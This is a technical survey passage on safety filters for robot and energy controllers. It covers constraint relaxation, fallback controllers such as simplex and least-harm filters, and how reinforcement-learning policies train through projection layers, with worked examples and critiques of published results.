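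Lee, Kim and Ames (2023), in *Hierarchical Relaxation of Safety-critical Controllers*, tested ranked constraints on a four-legged Unitree A1 robot. The robot had to cross an area with a high-priority region of heavy boxes and a lower-priority region of artificial turf with a lighter box at its centre. Their simpler program keeps the top constraint hard and adds squared slack to the lower one. Their hierarchical program first computes the action that would correct for the lower constraint alone. It then penalises any difference between that action's effect on the lower barrier function and the executed action's effect. The real robot hit the light box on its way to the goal under the simpler program but avoided it under the hierarchical one.

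This comparison mainly tests giving the lower constraint substantial weight against giving it little, so it is weaker evidence about the hierarchical structure than it seems. With equal weights, both programs penalise a violation of the lower constraint by the same amount whenever the proposal breaks it and an action exists that would satisfy it alone. They can then differ only in how they treat changes that leave extra room. But the paper reports tuned weights only for the hierarchical program, and its conclusion describes the simpler one as taking only the top constraint into account. The weight mattered in the simulations, where too large a value made the robot stray so far from its path that it had difficulty returning.

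For more than two constraints, Lee and colleagues found a single program with many weights too sensitive, so they propose a sequence of programs. Each program uses equalities to fix the effects on higher-ranked constraints, which quickly uses up the freedom in choosing an action. When the action has two dimensions, fixing the effects on the second and third constraints usually determines it, so a fourth constraint has no influence. Inequalities leave more freedom to satisfy lower-ranked constraints.

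### Dropping constraints

A small total violation can still involve many broken constraints. The two-stage method breaks C1 and C3 by 0.2 each, whereas dropping C3 breaks only that constraint, by 0.4. Dropping a constraint is better when a small violation is as bad as a large one, as with a rule that a vehicle either obeys or breaks. Finding the largest set of constraints that can hold together is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast for every large problem, so practical layers use heuristics.

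Rousseas and colleagues divide the constraints into hard ones, which they assume never conflict, and soft ones that the layer may drop. Their main algorithm repeatedly solves a linear program. The paper derives it from Farkas' lemma, but its variables also have a simpler meaning: they are the room bᵢ − gᵢ·a that some action a leaves in each constraint. The algorithm therefore

1. finds an action that satisfies the constraints in force and leaves as much room as possible in the dropped ones, at the expense of room in those already in force;
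2. reinstates every dropped constraint that this action satisfies;
3. repeats until it can reinstate no more.

Some action always satisfies every constraint in force, but the algorithm may not keep as many constraints in force as possible. It only narrows the initial set of actions, so it misses any better combination of constraints that only actions outside that set can satisfy.

In simulation, a robot had 30 seconds to cross a square field with 20-metre sides and 100 discs to avoid, half of them moving. The discs' combined area was larger than the field. Reaching the goal in time was a hard constraint, and avoiding the discs was soft. Over 50 random layouts, the new algorithm dropped 2.1% of the soft constraints on average and 14% at most. An older heuristic based on slack variables dropped 2.2% on average but up to 29%, and one that ranks constraints by their multipliers dropped 13.6%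 on average. The new algorithm took 38 milliseconds on average and at most 50, while the slack heuristic took 36 on average but up to 175. The new algorithm's advantage over the slack heuristic was therefore mainly in the worst cases. These priorities suit zones that a robot should merely prefer to avoid, but a safety layer would normally need avoidance to be the hard constraint and reaching the goal to be the soft one.

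A constraint that the layer drops has no effect on the action. If only C1 and C3 apply and the layer drops C1, the proposal (0.9, 0.8) satisfies C3, so the robot drives toward the wall at a speed of 0.9. Relaxing C1 just enough to satisfy C3 would limit the speed to 0.6. A layer can combine the two approaches by first choosing which constraints to give up and then keeping their violations as small as the others allow.

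### Slack that depends on the situation

*Exact-Safe MPPI* (2026) uses slack that relaxes a barrier condition away from the boundary of the safe set but not at it. In the simplest case, the condition becomes dh/dt ≥ −(1 + μ)α(h), where μ ≥ 0 is the slack. At the boundary, α(h) is zero, so μ has no effect. For the robot, C1 becomes a₁ ≤ (1 + μ)d, where d is the distance to the wall. At 0.2 metres, μ = 2 allows the speed of 0.6 that C3 requires, but at 0.02 metres the same speed needs μ = 29, and at the wall no value is enough. This slack is useful when a barrier condition is more cautious than necessary. When two constraints truly conflict, it only delays the conflict, and the layer still needs another response at the boundary.

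Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, scale the slack by the uncertainty of a learned safety critic. They train several critics to predict whether a four-legged robot will avoid failure over a short horizon, and use the standard deviation σ of their predictions as a measure of uncertainty. With one linear constraint and slack variable ξ, the layer has to

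minimise ‖a − a₀‖² + wξ² subject to g·a ≤ b + σξ and ξ ≥ 0.

If the proposal exceeds the constraint by v, the solution is

a* = a₀ − vg/(‖g‖² + σ²/w).

This is the one-constraint formula with a larger divisor, and it leaves a fraction σ²/(w‖g‖² + σ²) of the violation uncorrected. With w‖g‖² = 1, that fraction is about 1% when σ is 0.1 and half when σ is 1. Without actuator limits, some action always satisfies a single linear constraint unless g is zero. Ju and colleagues present the slack as a relaxation for cases where no action does, but their formula leaves part of every violation uncorrected whenever the critics disagree, even if a full correction is possible.

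One objection is that this permits the largest violations where uncertainty is highest. Unfamiliar states are often dangerous, and disagreement between critics is a reason for caution. However, when the critics disagree, the direction g may also be wrong, so a large correction along it could destabilise a robot that would otherwise have stayed upright. The paper also uses the average of the most pessimistic critics as its safety estimate, which makes the constraint stricter when the critics disagree. This does not fully answer the objection. If disagreement increases the estimated violation in proportion to σ, the divisor still grows with σ², so beyond some level of disagreement the correction shrinks as uncertainty rises.

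In simulation, the robot faced random errors in its actions and sudden pushes on flat and uneven ground. It succeeded more often with this layer than with no layer or with a learned barrier function, and most corrections occurred when uncertainty was high and predicted safety was low. The ablation varies how far ahead the critics predict, but not how the slack depends on σ, so the results do not show whether the scaling helped. A more cautious design would cap the total slack σξ at a fixed amount and switch to a fallback whenever the correction needs more slack than that.

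## Choosing a fallback action or controller

Relaxing the constraints gives the layer an action in most conflicts, but the solver can still crash or run out of time, and a builder may have kept some constraints hard. When the correction returns nothing, the layer has six main options:

| Response | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Execute the proposed action anyway | Needs no computation and does not interrupt the task | Removes protection when it is most needed |
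| Clip the proposed action to the actuator limits | Keeps the command within what the machine can do | Ignores every safety constraint |
| Stop | Simple to build and check | Some machines fall or crash when they stop |
| Continue the last verified plan | The layer has already checked the plan | Needs an earlier plan whose predictions still hold |
| Hand over to a backup controller | Responds to the current state, and engineers can verify it separately | Works only if the switch happens early enough |
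| Take the action with the least predicted harm | Gives an answer even when no safe action exists | Is only as good as the prediction |

The braking robot shows how much the choice of fallback matters. At position 0.6 and speed 1, with a maximum braking rate of 1, it can no longer stop before its limit at position 1. If the policy proposes holding the speed, executing that command takes the robot past the limit at speed 1. Clipping leaves the command unchanged because it is already within the actuator limits. Full braking limits the overshoot to 0.1, the smallest possible. If the layer constrains only the next position, it detects the conflict only when the robot reaches the limit, and full braking from there overshoots by 0.5.

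Executing the proposed action is reasonable only when the solver has failed for a reason other than conflicting constraints and a direct test shows that the proposal is safe. The test takes one inner product per linear constraint, so the layer can run it before it calls the solver. A layer that executes the proposal without this test stops protecting the machine when the constraints conflict, as did the version without slack that Sheebaelhamd and colleagues tested.

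Clipping is useful as a last step after any other response. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, distinguish hard clipping, such as max(−1, min(1, u)), from smooth versions such as tanh(u). The tanh version also changes commands already within the limits, for example from 0.5 to 0.46, so it can undo an exact correction.

### Switching to a backup controller

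The *simplex architecture* pairs an unverified high-performance controller, such as a learned policy, with a simpler, trusted backup. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to test and update controllers on running safety-critical systems. The backup does not have to perform the task, an asymmetry that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls fundamental to the design.

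In the version that Hobbs and colleagues set out, the layer does the following at each time step:

1. it predicts the state to which the proposed action would lead;
2. it checks whether the backup could keep the system safe from that state;
3. it executes the proposed action if the check succeeds, and the backup's action if not.

Engineers can prepare the check in advance by computing a set of states that satisfy the constraints and that the system never leaves while the backup is running. For complex systems, such a set is hard to compute and may be much smaller than necessary. The layer can instead simulate the backup from the predicted state. Every simulated state must satisfy the constraints, and the last must lie in a small set known to be safe, such as the states in which the system is at rest. Simulation adapts more easily to changing surroundings, but its predictions become less accurate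 further into the future.

If the model is accurate and the backup works from the starting state, the backup also works from every later state. This is because the safety layer allows a proposed action only if the resulting state passes the check, and the backup's actions keep the system in states where the backup works.

The layer has to check the next state. Suppose the braking robot's policy always holds speed 1, and the layer acts every 0.1 seconds. At position 0.4, the proposed action takes the robot to 0.5, where full braking can still stop it exactly at 1, so the layer allows the action. At 0.5, the proposed action would take the robot to 0.6, too far to stop by 1, so the layer brakes and the robot stops at 1. A monitor that checked only the current state would accept 0.5, let the robot continue to 0.6 and brake too late. The switch also needs a margin for delay. If the brakes take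 another 0.1 seconds to respond, the robot travels 0.1 further before it starts to slow down.

The inequality in Hobbs and colleagues' introductory switching example is reversed. As printed, it would run the backup only when the system is safely inside its limits. Their later algorithms are correct, and a builder should copy those instead.

Simplex can intervene more strongly than necessary. At 0.45, braking at about half the maximum rate would keep the robot able to stop in time, but the backup brakes fully. To avoid this, a layer can normally use projection and switch to the backup only when projection fails. The projection must then keep the system in states from which the backup works. For the braking robot, that means constraining the stopping point instead of just the next position.

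The same timing problem arises in aviation. In 2014, F-16 fighter jets began to carry an automatic system for avoiding collisions with the ground. Here the unverified controller is the pilot, and the backup is a single manoeuvre that rolls the wings level and pulls up. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

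Switching to the backup early gives more margin but interrupts pilots who are in control. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and started the recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The designers used the pilots' ratings to decide that the system should intervene less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot said a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The backup can also cause harm if its inputs are wrong. If a navigation sensor failed, the aircraft could roll upside down and pull into the ground, so the system does not act when a subsystem it relies on has failed.

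The layer also needs a rule for returning control to the policy. In the traditional design the backup stays in control forever, as Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. They add a way to switch back and retrain the policy. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), control returns to the policy once the system is safe and stable. If the layer switches back as soon as the proposed action passes the check, it may alternate between the two controllers. A *latched* design avoids this by keeping the backup in control until a separate condition is met, such as a fixed time passing or an operator approving the switch. The F-16 system holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the ground.

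Having several backups can reintroduce conflicts between constraints. An aircraft may have one manoeuvre for avoiding the ground and another for staying out of a forbidden zone. Hobbs and colleagues describe a modular system that handles the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, and may therefore enter the forbidden zone to avoid the ground. An integrated system can search for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it is much more expensive to develop.

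### Storing a fail-safe plan

Verifying a backup controller for every state can be as hard as verifying the policy. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces this advance verification with checks during operation. The backup can then be a predictive controller or a neural network that sometimes returns an unsafe plan. In one case study, neural networks that occasionally output unsafe commands still prevented collisions in groups of simulated F-16s.

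The sampling filter that stores a sequence of safe actions works in the same way. At each step, the layer

1. predicts the state to which the proposed action would lead;
2. asks the backup for a plan from that state;
3. checks that the plan satisfies every constraint and ends in a state where the system can stay safe;
4. executes the proposed action and stores the new plan if the check succeeds;
5. otherwise executes the next action of the stored plan.

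When the braking robot is at 0.4, the proposed action is to hold speed, which would take it to 0.5. The layer finds a plan of ten braking steps that starts at 0.5 and ends at 1, so it stores the plan and lets the robot continue. At 0.5, the proposed action would lead to a state from which no plan exists, so the layer executes the first braking step of the stored plan instead. A poor backup therefore only makes the layer intervene more often.

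This guarantee requires a safe plan at the start, which a robot that begins at 0.6 with speed 1 doesn't have. The stored plan must also remain valid until it ends. If the layer checked the plan only for a stationary pedestrian, the plan may lead to a collision when the pedestrian starts walking. The check therefore has to cover every movement and disturbance that could occur during the plan, which makes long plans harder to approve.

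Kochdumper and colleagues offer two ways to extend their shield's guarantee beyond its planning horizon. A separate fail-safe planner can take over when the shield finds no safe trajectory, or the shield can require every plan to end with the system stopped in a safe state.

### Treating a solver timeout

When the solver times out, the machine still needs a command at the deadline. Kochdumper and colleagues recommend continuing the previous safe solution or executing a fail-safe manoeuvre. Either one has to be ready before the solver starts, because no time is left to compute it after a timeout.

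Continuing the previous plan can have a different result from repeating the previous action. Suppose the solver times out when the braking robot is at 0.5 and its last action was to hold speed. Repeating that action takes the robot to 0.6, where it can no longer stop in time. The next action in the previous plan is full braking, which stops the robot at 1.

Some solvers find a usable action before they finish. Branch and bound often finds a safe action well before it proves that no other safe action is closer to the proposed one. If time runs out, the layer can test this action against the original constraints and execute it if it passes. The solver's time limit should leave enough time for this test. The active-set method that starts at the proposed action usually does not produce a safe action until it finishes.

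A layer that has crashed cannot start its own fallback. Hobbs and colleagues suggest monitoring for input values outside a reasonable range and for a missing "heartbeat", a signal that each component sends regularly while it is working. A separate device, such as the motor controller, can start the fallback when the heartbeat stops. Ordinary tests may never use the fallback, as happened with CALOS, so builders also need to trigger it deliberately.

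### A fallback for large corrections

*An adaptive safety layer with hard constraints for safe reinforcement learning* (Ceusters, Putratama and colleagues, 2023) describes an energy-management layer that can use its fallback even when a correction exists. The simulated site has a gas boiler, a heat pump, a unit that produces both heat and electricity, and storage for heat and electricity. Heat production must match demand. The layer computes the nearest action that satisfies the constraints and executes it unless the correction exceeds a threshold, in which case it follows a simple rule. The combined unit supplies the heat when demand is within its range, and the boiler covers demand below or above that range.

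The reasoning is that a proposed action far from the safe set is probably a poor one, and the safe action nearest to it may be poor too. The table compares the layer with and without this rule. The score combines energy cost and comfort, and a trained agent without a layer scores 100%. The heat error is the average mismatch between production and demand, as a share of the range of demand.

| Method | Score before training | Score after training | Heat error before training | Heat error after training |
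|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest safe action only | 86.1% | 103.4% | 3.1% | 2.3% |
| Nearest safe action with fallback | 92.4% | 103.2% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| Fallback rule alone | 97.2% | – | 2.4% | – |

The fallback improved early operation but had almost no effect on safety or on the final policy. A version that also learned to correct its constraint models reached 104.9% after training, but its average computation time rose from about 0.26 to 1.9 seconds, which is acceptable for a system that acts every 15 minutes.

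The published algorithm has no separate step for when the correction problem has no solution. The distance to an empty set is in principle infinite, so it would exceed the threshold and trigger the fallback, but a failed solver may return no distance or a meaningless one. The layer should therefore check the solver's status before comparing the distance with the threshold.

In *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning*, Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues (2024) tested the layer for 48 days on four reproductions of household electrical installations. Each had solar panels, a battery and an emulated car charger, and the layer ran every five seconds to keep grid power within its limit. The solver worked 99.97% of the time, which implies about 250 crashes in the roughly 829,000 runs for each control method. The researchers found no clear cause or sign of infeasibility, and suspect that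 the solver was unstable. The paper does not report which command the equipment received after a crash.

The design of this fallback has several weaknesses:

- It puts the battery in a mode that stores surplus solar power and releases it to meet household demand, then runs the safety layer again to limit the car charger. The second run can fail for the same reason as the first.
- It starts only when the distance exceeds 1,000,000. The equations express actions as fractions of maximum power, so no ordinary correction would come close to that.
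- The printed distance adds the battery and charger corrections before squaring them. Large changes in opposite directions can therefore cancel and count as no correction at all.
- The battery mode is not always safe. A rule-based controller that used it needed more corrections than any other method, because it drained the battery early and left nothing for later peaks in demand.

The layer also overestimated how much power a nearly empty battery could deliver, which explains many of the times a house exceeded its grid limit. A fallback that relies on the same battery is exposed to the same error.

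### Machines that cannot simply stop

Stopping works as a fallback when the machine can remain safely at rest. An aeroplane in flight cannot, so its backup controller may fly it in a circle through clear airspace. Hobbs and colleagues also describe a spacecraft whose fallback is an orbit that keeps it at a safe distance from its target without using its thrusters.

A walking humanoid cannot always freeze either. Mid-step, its centre of mass may be outside the area of the supporting foot, so it needs the next step to avoid falling. It then topples if its joints lock and collapses if its motors lose power. Even a balanced robot may need to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright. A safe response could be to finish the step, kneel or fall away from people. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a humanoid from Agility Robotics that drops to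 its knees when a person comes round a corner.

Standards do not yet specify which response is right. The European Union's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. In September 2026, Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported on a guide covering five texts from the International Organization for Standardization on the safety of humanoid and legged robots, none of which had yet been published. Jin (2026), in *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов*, reports on the first international standard for walking robots, which appears to cover performance on stairs, slopes and obstacles rather than safe failure. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards lag behind the technology. For now, builders have to define and justify a safe response for their own machine.

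### Taking the action with the least predicted harm

When harm is unavoidable, the safety layer can look for the least harmful action. *FAITH* (MIT and Amazon, October 2026) trains a neural network to find this action without a model of the dynamics or a separate fallback controller.

It starts from a harm function h(s), which is positive in unsafe states and grows with the severity of the violation. A safety critic Q(s, a) estimates the lowest peak harm that is still achievable after taking action a in state s. The exact value satisfies

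Q(s, a) = max{h(s), min over a′ of Q(s′, a′)},

where s′ is the next state. The peak is either the harm now or the lowest peak achievable from the next state. A second network, the backup actor, learns to choose the action a′ with the lowest predicted harm. An action counts as safe if Q(s, a) + δ ≤ 0, where δ is a safety margin.

For the braking robot, let h be its position minus 1. At position 0.6 and speed 1, braking fully gives a peak harm of 0.1. Holding speed for one 0.1-second step before braking fully gives 0.2, and accelerating fully for that step before braking gives 0.31. No action is safe, but the critic can still rank the actions by peak harm.

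The filter is a third network, which takes the state and the proposed action a₀ and outputs a correction. The training loss for the executed action a is

‖a − a₀‖² + λ max(0, Q(s, a) + δ).

This is the linear slack penalty applied to a learned constraint, so a large enough λ gives the nearest safe action when one exists. The same network also handles the case where no safe action exists. The second term is then positive for every action, so increasing λ moves the output towards the action with the least predicted harm.

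A short argument limits the extra harm when no action is safe. Let a_λ be the action that minimises the loss and a_Q the action with the least predicted harm. The loss of a_λ is no greater than that of a_Q, so

λ(Q(s, a_λ) − Q(s, a_Q)) ≤ ‖a_Q − a₀‖² ≤ diam(A)²,

where diam(A) is the largest distance between any two permitted actions. Dividing by λ shows that the excess predicted harm is at most diam(A)²/λ.

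If the braking robot's policy proposes holding speed and λ = 10, the best output is to brake at half the maximum rate. The predicted peak harm is about 0.149, which is 0.049 above the minimum. The bound on this excess is loose, at 2²/10 = 0.4. With λ above about 21, the robot brakes fully. The bound weakens as the number of action dimensions grows. If each of 29 joint commands ranged from −1 to 1, λ would have to be at least 11,600 to guarantee an excess of at most 0.01. The bound holds only if the network minimises the loss exactly, and it limits the *predicted* harm, which may be wrong.

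The first test was similar to the braking example. A simulated point with limited acceleration had to stay between −1 and 1, while the reward encouraged it to leave that range. FAITH kept it inside from every starting state where this was possible. From the 350 starting states where leaving was unavoidable, FAITH braked immediately, and its average peak harm was 0.1499, the same as for the mathematically optimal controller. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a large penalty for harm did equally well on these states.

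The main test used a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with 29 joints. It had to follow a commanded walking velocity without any part of its body entering protected regions, which represented people. In a harder version, a push hit the robot at the start of each run. Falling did not count as unsafe. The comparison method was a barrier-function filter that corrected only the commanded walking velocity. The filter's gain α determined how quickly the robot could approach a region. Each result covers 4,096 runs.

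| Method | Safe runs, walking | Return, walking | Safe runs, pushed | Return, pushed | Peak harm, pushed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123.2 | 0.253 |
| Velocity filter, α = 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 115.5 | 0.172 |
| Velocity filter, α = 0.1 | 99.95% | 2,182 | 83.35% | 116.3 | 0.175 |
| Velocity filter, α = 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117.1 | 0.165 |
| Velocity filter, α = 5 | 94.80% | 2,373 | 60.11% | 115.5 | 0.166 |
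| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80.0 | 0.153 |

For walking, FAITH kept 97% of the unfiltered return and had about 2 unsafe runs. The velocity filter with α = 1 earned almost the same return but had about 12 unsafe runs. FAITH's reduction in unsafe runs is clear, though small in absolute terms.

The results with a push are weaker evidence. FAITH's lead over the best velocity filter is about 38 runs out of 4,096, which could be due to chance. Its return was also 31% lower, because the robot often gave up its balance to fall away from the protected region. In the runs where every method failed, FAITH had the lowest peak harm (the average deepest intrusion), but the depth varied far more between runs than between methods. None of the alternatives had a dedicated controller for falling safely, so the test does not show whether a learned filter is better than such a controller.

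The penalty weight λ had a large effect in the simpler tasks. At a quarter of the chosen maximum weight, the point stayed safe in only 0.01% of the runs where safety was possible, and average peak harm from the other starts more than doubled to 0.33. At half the maximum, it stayed safe in 99.99% of runs, but peak harm was still slightly higher, at 0.161. Doubling the maximum kept every run safe and slightly reduced the return. In a simulated driving task, a quarter of the maximum gave 95.3% safe runs, so the required weight depends on the task.

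Another test replaced the filter network with a search. The search kept the proposed action if the critic accepted it. Otherwise, it tried 1,025 random actions and executed the accepted one nearest to the proposal or, if none was accepted, the one with the least predicted harm. The search matched the network on the point task, but it was 18 times slower and was safe in 96.9% of driving runs, compared with 100% for the network. The network's better performance is surprising because it only approximates the correction the search looks for. One possible reason is that the critic and policy had trained with the network and were less accurate for the actions the search selected.

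The critic also needed examples of the backup actor's behaviour. Without them, the average share of safe runs on the point task fell from 100% to 83.9%, with large differences between training runs.

FAITH has no formal safety guarantee, because the critic uses discounted values, λ is finite and all the networks make errors. In demonstrations on the real G1, the robot stayed upright after a light push and fell away from boxes after a strong one, landing on its legs and torso. The researchers report no success rates for these trials and did not measure the effects of sensor noise or delay. The harm function also leaves out the force of an impact and the injury it would cause, so a light touch and a heavy blow count equally if they reach the same depth.

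## Training a policy through the layer

When a policy trains with a safety layer, its rewards come from the executed action, which may differ from the one it proposed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways for the learning algorithm to handle this difference.

In the *environment arrangement*, the algorithm treats the layer as part of the environment. It records the proposed action with the resulting reward and next state, so any standard algorithm works unchanged. In the *policy arrangement*, the layer is the last step of the policy. The algorithm records the executed action and passes gradients back through the correction to the network, as *OptLayer* does.

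The choice matters most for algorithms with a deterministic policy, such as TD3. A *critic* network estimates the action value Q(s, a), and each update shifts the policy's action in the direction that raises this estimate. The critic takes the proposed action as input in the environment arrangement and the executed action in the policy arrangement.

### What binding constraints do to the gradient

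In the policy arrangement, each update multiplies three terms: the effect of the network's parameters on the proposal, the effect of the proposal on the executed action, and the slope of Q at the executed action. The layer determines the middle term. If the binding constraints are the rows of G, the executed action is a = a₀ − Gᵀ(GGᵀ)⁻¹(Ga₀ − b), and its derivative with respect to a₀ is

P = I − Gᵀ(GGᵀ)⁻¹G.

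Multiplying the gradient by P keeps the part along the binding boundaries and removes the part perpendicular to them. Each independent binding constraint removes one dimension.

Suppose Q rises by 1 per unit of forward speed and by 2 per unit of sideways speed, so its slope is (1, 2). If only C1 binds for the robot on the floor, P reduces this to (0, 2), and the policy learns only about its sideways speed. If only C2 binds, the result is (−0.5, 0.5), so the policy learns to trade forward speed for sideways speed. If both bind, the result is (0, 0), and the policy learns nothing from that step. The same happens if C1 and a motor limit on a₂ both bind. A robot with 29 joints and five binding constraints still has 24 directions to learn from.

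*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* gives the derivative for curved boundaries as N(NᵀHN)⁻¹Nᵀ, where the columns of N are perpendicular unit vectors along the binding boundaries and H is the identity plus the sum of each binding constraint's curvature times its multiplier. For linear constraints, H is the identity and the formula reduces to P. For a disc of radius 1 and a proposal at distance 2 from its centre, the gradient along the edge is halved. The formula requires the gradients of the binding constraints to be linearly independent.

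Gros, Zanon and Bemporad also warn that training the critic on executed actions while leaving the projection out of the policy's gradient generally biases that gradient. With the slope (1, 2) and C1 binding, every such update would raise the proposed forward speed, even though the executed speed would stay at 0.2.

Algorithms with a stochastic policy draw actions at random and make the better ones more likely, so they do not need the layer's derivative. But projection moves whole regions of draws onto single boundary points, where the executed actions no longer have an ordinary probability density. The paper therefore uses the log-probability of the original draw together with the *advantage* of the executed action, meaning how much better it is than the policy's average. It is easy to use the log-probability of the executed action by mistake.

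Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two arrangements produce identical updates for a common group of these algorithms, such as A2C, whose critic estimates only the value of states. The environment arrangement is the obvious choice for them because it needs no derivative.

### Many proposals, one executed action

When C1 and C2 both apply, the layer turns every proposal with a₂ ≥ 0.3 and a₁ ≥ a₂ − 0.1 into (0.2, 0.3). These proposals make up about 8% of the robot's velocity box, and they all earn the same reward. Markgraf and colleagues call this many-to-one correction *action aliasing*.

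In the environment arrangement, an exact critic would be flat across this region, so the policy would get no gradient there. But the errors in a learned critic create a slope that may still lead the policy out of the region. In the policy arrangement, P removes the same directions at every step, however accurate the critic is. The paper therefore predicts that aliasing does more harm in the policy arrangement.

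Both arrangements have the same best achievable return, because they differ only in whether the algorithm treats the layer as part of the policy or part of the environment. The proof assumes a nonempty, convex safe set. Convexity makes the nearest action unique, but the main step requires only that each safe action be the layer's output for some proposal. The result should therefore extend to nonconvex sets if the layer breaks ties by a fixed rule.

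### Penalising the correction

The usual remedy is to add a penalty of w‖a₀ − a‖² on the correction, where w is a weight. For a convex safe set, the penalty's gradient with respect to the proposal is 2w(a₀ − a). This gradient lies entirely in the directions that P removes, so the penalty provides a training signal in those directions. For the robot at the corner, the penalty moves the proposal (0.9, 0.8) straight towards (0.2, 0.3).

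The penalty can enter training in three ways:

- **Reward penalty:** the algorithm subtracts it from the reward in the environment arrangement, so the critic also accounts for future corrections.
- **Correction loss:** the algorithm adds it to the policy's loss in the policy arrangement. It is zero inside the safe set, so it can bring proposals to the boundary but no further.
- **Penalty critic:** a second critic, which Markgraf and colleagues introduce for the policy arrangement, predicts the total of future penalties after each proposal. It can move proposals into the interior of the safe set if that avoids later corrections.

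They tested these remedies on four simulated tasks, with seven training runs each. The table gives the average test return with TD3, where higher is better. Each remedy's result uses the best of four weights between 0.1 and 2.

| Task | Environment, no remedy | Environment, reward penalty | Policy, no remedy | Policy, correction loss | Policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
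| Stabilising a quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigating past obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Managing a building's energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, the policy arrangement did much worse on three of the four tasks, partly because several training runs failed to converge. With the better of its two remedies, it did about as well as or better than the environment arrangement with a reward penalty on every task, but training took 3.5 to 12.5 times as long. The penalty critic did best where good actions lie inside the safe set, as in balancing. The correction loss did best in navigation, where an obstacle always stands between the robot and its goal and the best safe action is usually on the boundary.

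The comparison favours the remedies somewhat, because each had four attempts and the plain versions had one. The paper also lists identical results for the correction loss on the energy task under TD3 and A2C. One set was almost certainly copied by mistake, so the −13.6 may not be a TD3 result.

The weight needs tuning for each task. In the environment arrangement, a weight of 2 reduced the pendulum's return from −11.5 to −45.5. In navigation, the same weight reduced the return from −34 to −48 and increased the number of corrections per episode from 84 to 97. Penalising the size of corrections does not necessarily make them rarer, so a builder should record both their size and their number.

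*SAGE* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps part of the gradient that would otherwise be lost. During training, it centres the policy's random proposals on a softened correction, which penalises squared slack with weight κ. An exact quadratic program (QP) still corrects each proposal before execution. The softened correction has the derivative (I + κGᵀG)⁻¹, which never reduces the gradient to zero in any direction. With κ = 10 at the robot's corner, 4% to 21% of the gradient remains, depending on the direction.

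They tested the method on three carriers moving a shared load through nine simulated scenarios. Adding an exact layer to ordinary training reduced collision steps from 127.5 to 1.9 per thousand, but success fell from 67.3% to 59.3% and the share of runs with a dropped load rose from 16.0% to 37.4%. Softening the correction brought success back to 67.7%. Coordinating the carriers' policy updates instead brought it back to 66.9%, so the lost gradient is probably not the only reason for the drop in success.

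### Jumps, relaxation and fallbacks during training

A disconnected safe set removes more information than a corner does. Suppose passing the obstacle on the right earns the steering policy a reward of 1 and passing on the left earns 0. The layer turns a proposal of 0.05, and every nearby proposal, into −0.3. The derivative is therefore zero, and nothing indicates that a proposal of 0.11 would earn the reward. At 0.1, the executed command jumps and has no derivative. When the binding constraints change on a convex set, the projection has only a kink. *Hard Constraints, Smooth Gradients* (2026) notes that the projection still has a derivative in each direction there.

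Random exploration can recover the missing signal. If the policy proposes 0.05 and adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 31% of its noisy proposals exceed 0.1 and earn the reward. If it proposes −0.2, only about 0.1% do. A correction penalty can make rewarded proposals rarer. The safe command nearest to 0.05 is −0.3, so the penalty moves the policy towards −0.3 and away from the proposals that earn the reward.

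Relaxation can give the policy an incentive to create conflicts. Suppose the reward grows with the robot's forward speed. When only C1 applies, that speed is limited to 0.2. When C3 conflicts with C1, a layer with equal linear penalties lets it reach 0.6. The policy therefore gets more reward during conflicts and may learn to create them, for example by letting the vehicle behind catch up. Subtracting a large enough multiple of the slack from the reward removes this incentive.

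A fallback action does not depend on the proposal that triggered it, so no gradient passes through, but the policy still receives the reward. The energy rule of Ceusters and colleagues scored better than an untrained policy with a projection layer. In such a system, the policy could raise its early score by proposing actions bad enough to trigger the rule. Penalizing each trigger would discourage this. *FAITH* sometimes runs its backup actor during training, but uses those runs only to train its safety networks, not the task policy.

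### Whether a perfect layer costs any reward

These difficulties concern how a policy learns. Whether the layer also lowers the best return that any policy could reach is a separate question, and *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that a *perfect filter* does not. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues define such a filter by two properties:

- every action it outputs keeps the system in the maximal controlled-invariant safe set;
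- it leaves every proposed action that already does so unchanged.

The filter can then output every safe action and no others. In every state, the best result over all proposals equals the best result over all safe actions, so the filtered problem and the safety-constrained problem have the same optimal value. If a policy's return is within ε of the best in the filtered environment, then running that policy with the filter gives a return within ε of that of the best policy that never violates safety.

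The proof does not require the filter to choose the nearest safe action, and the safe set does not have to be convex or connected. A jump between pieces therefore costs nothing in principle. The other assumptions are harder to meet:

| Assumption | How a real layer can break it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Every episode starts in the maximal safe set | The robot starts too fast and too close to its limit | No safe action exists, so no perfect filter does either |
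| The filter never lets an unsafe action through | The model or the safety critic is wrong | Violations occur, and the system may leave the safe set |
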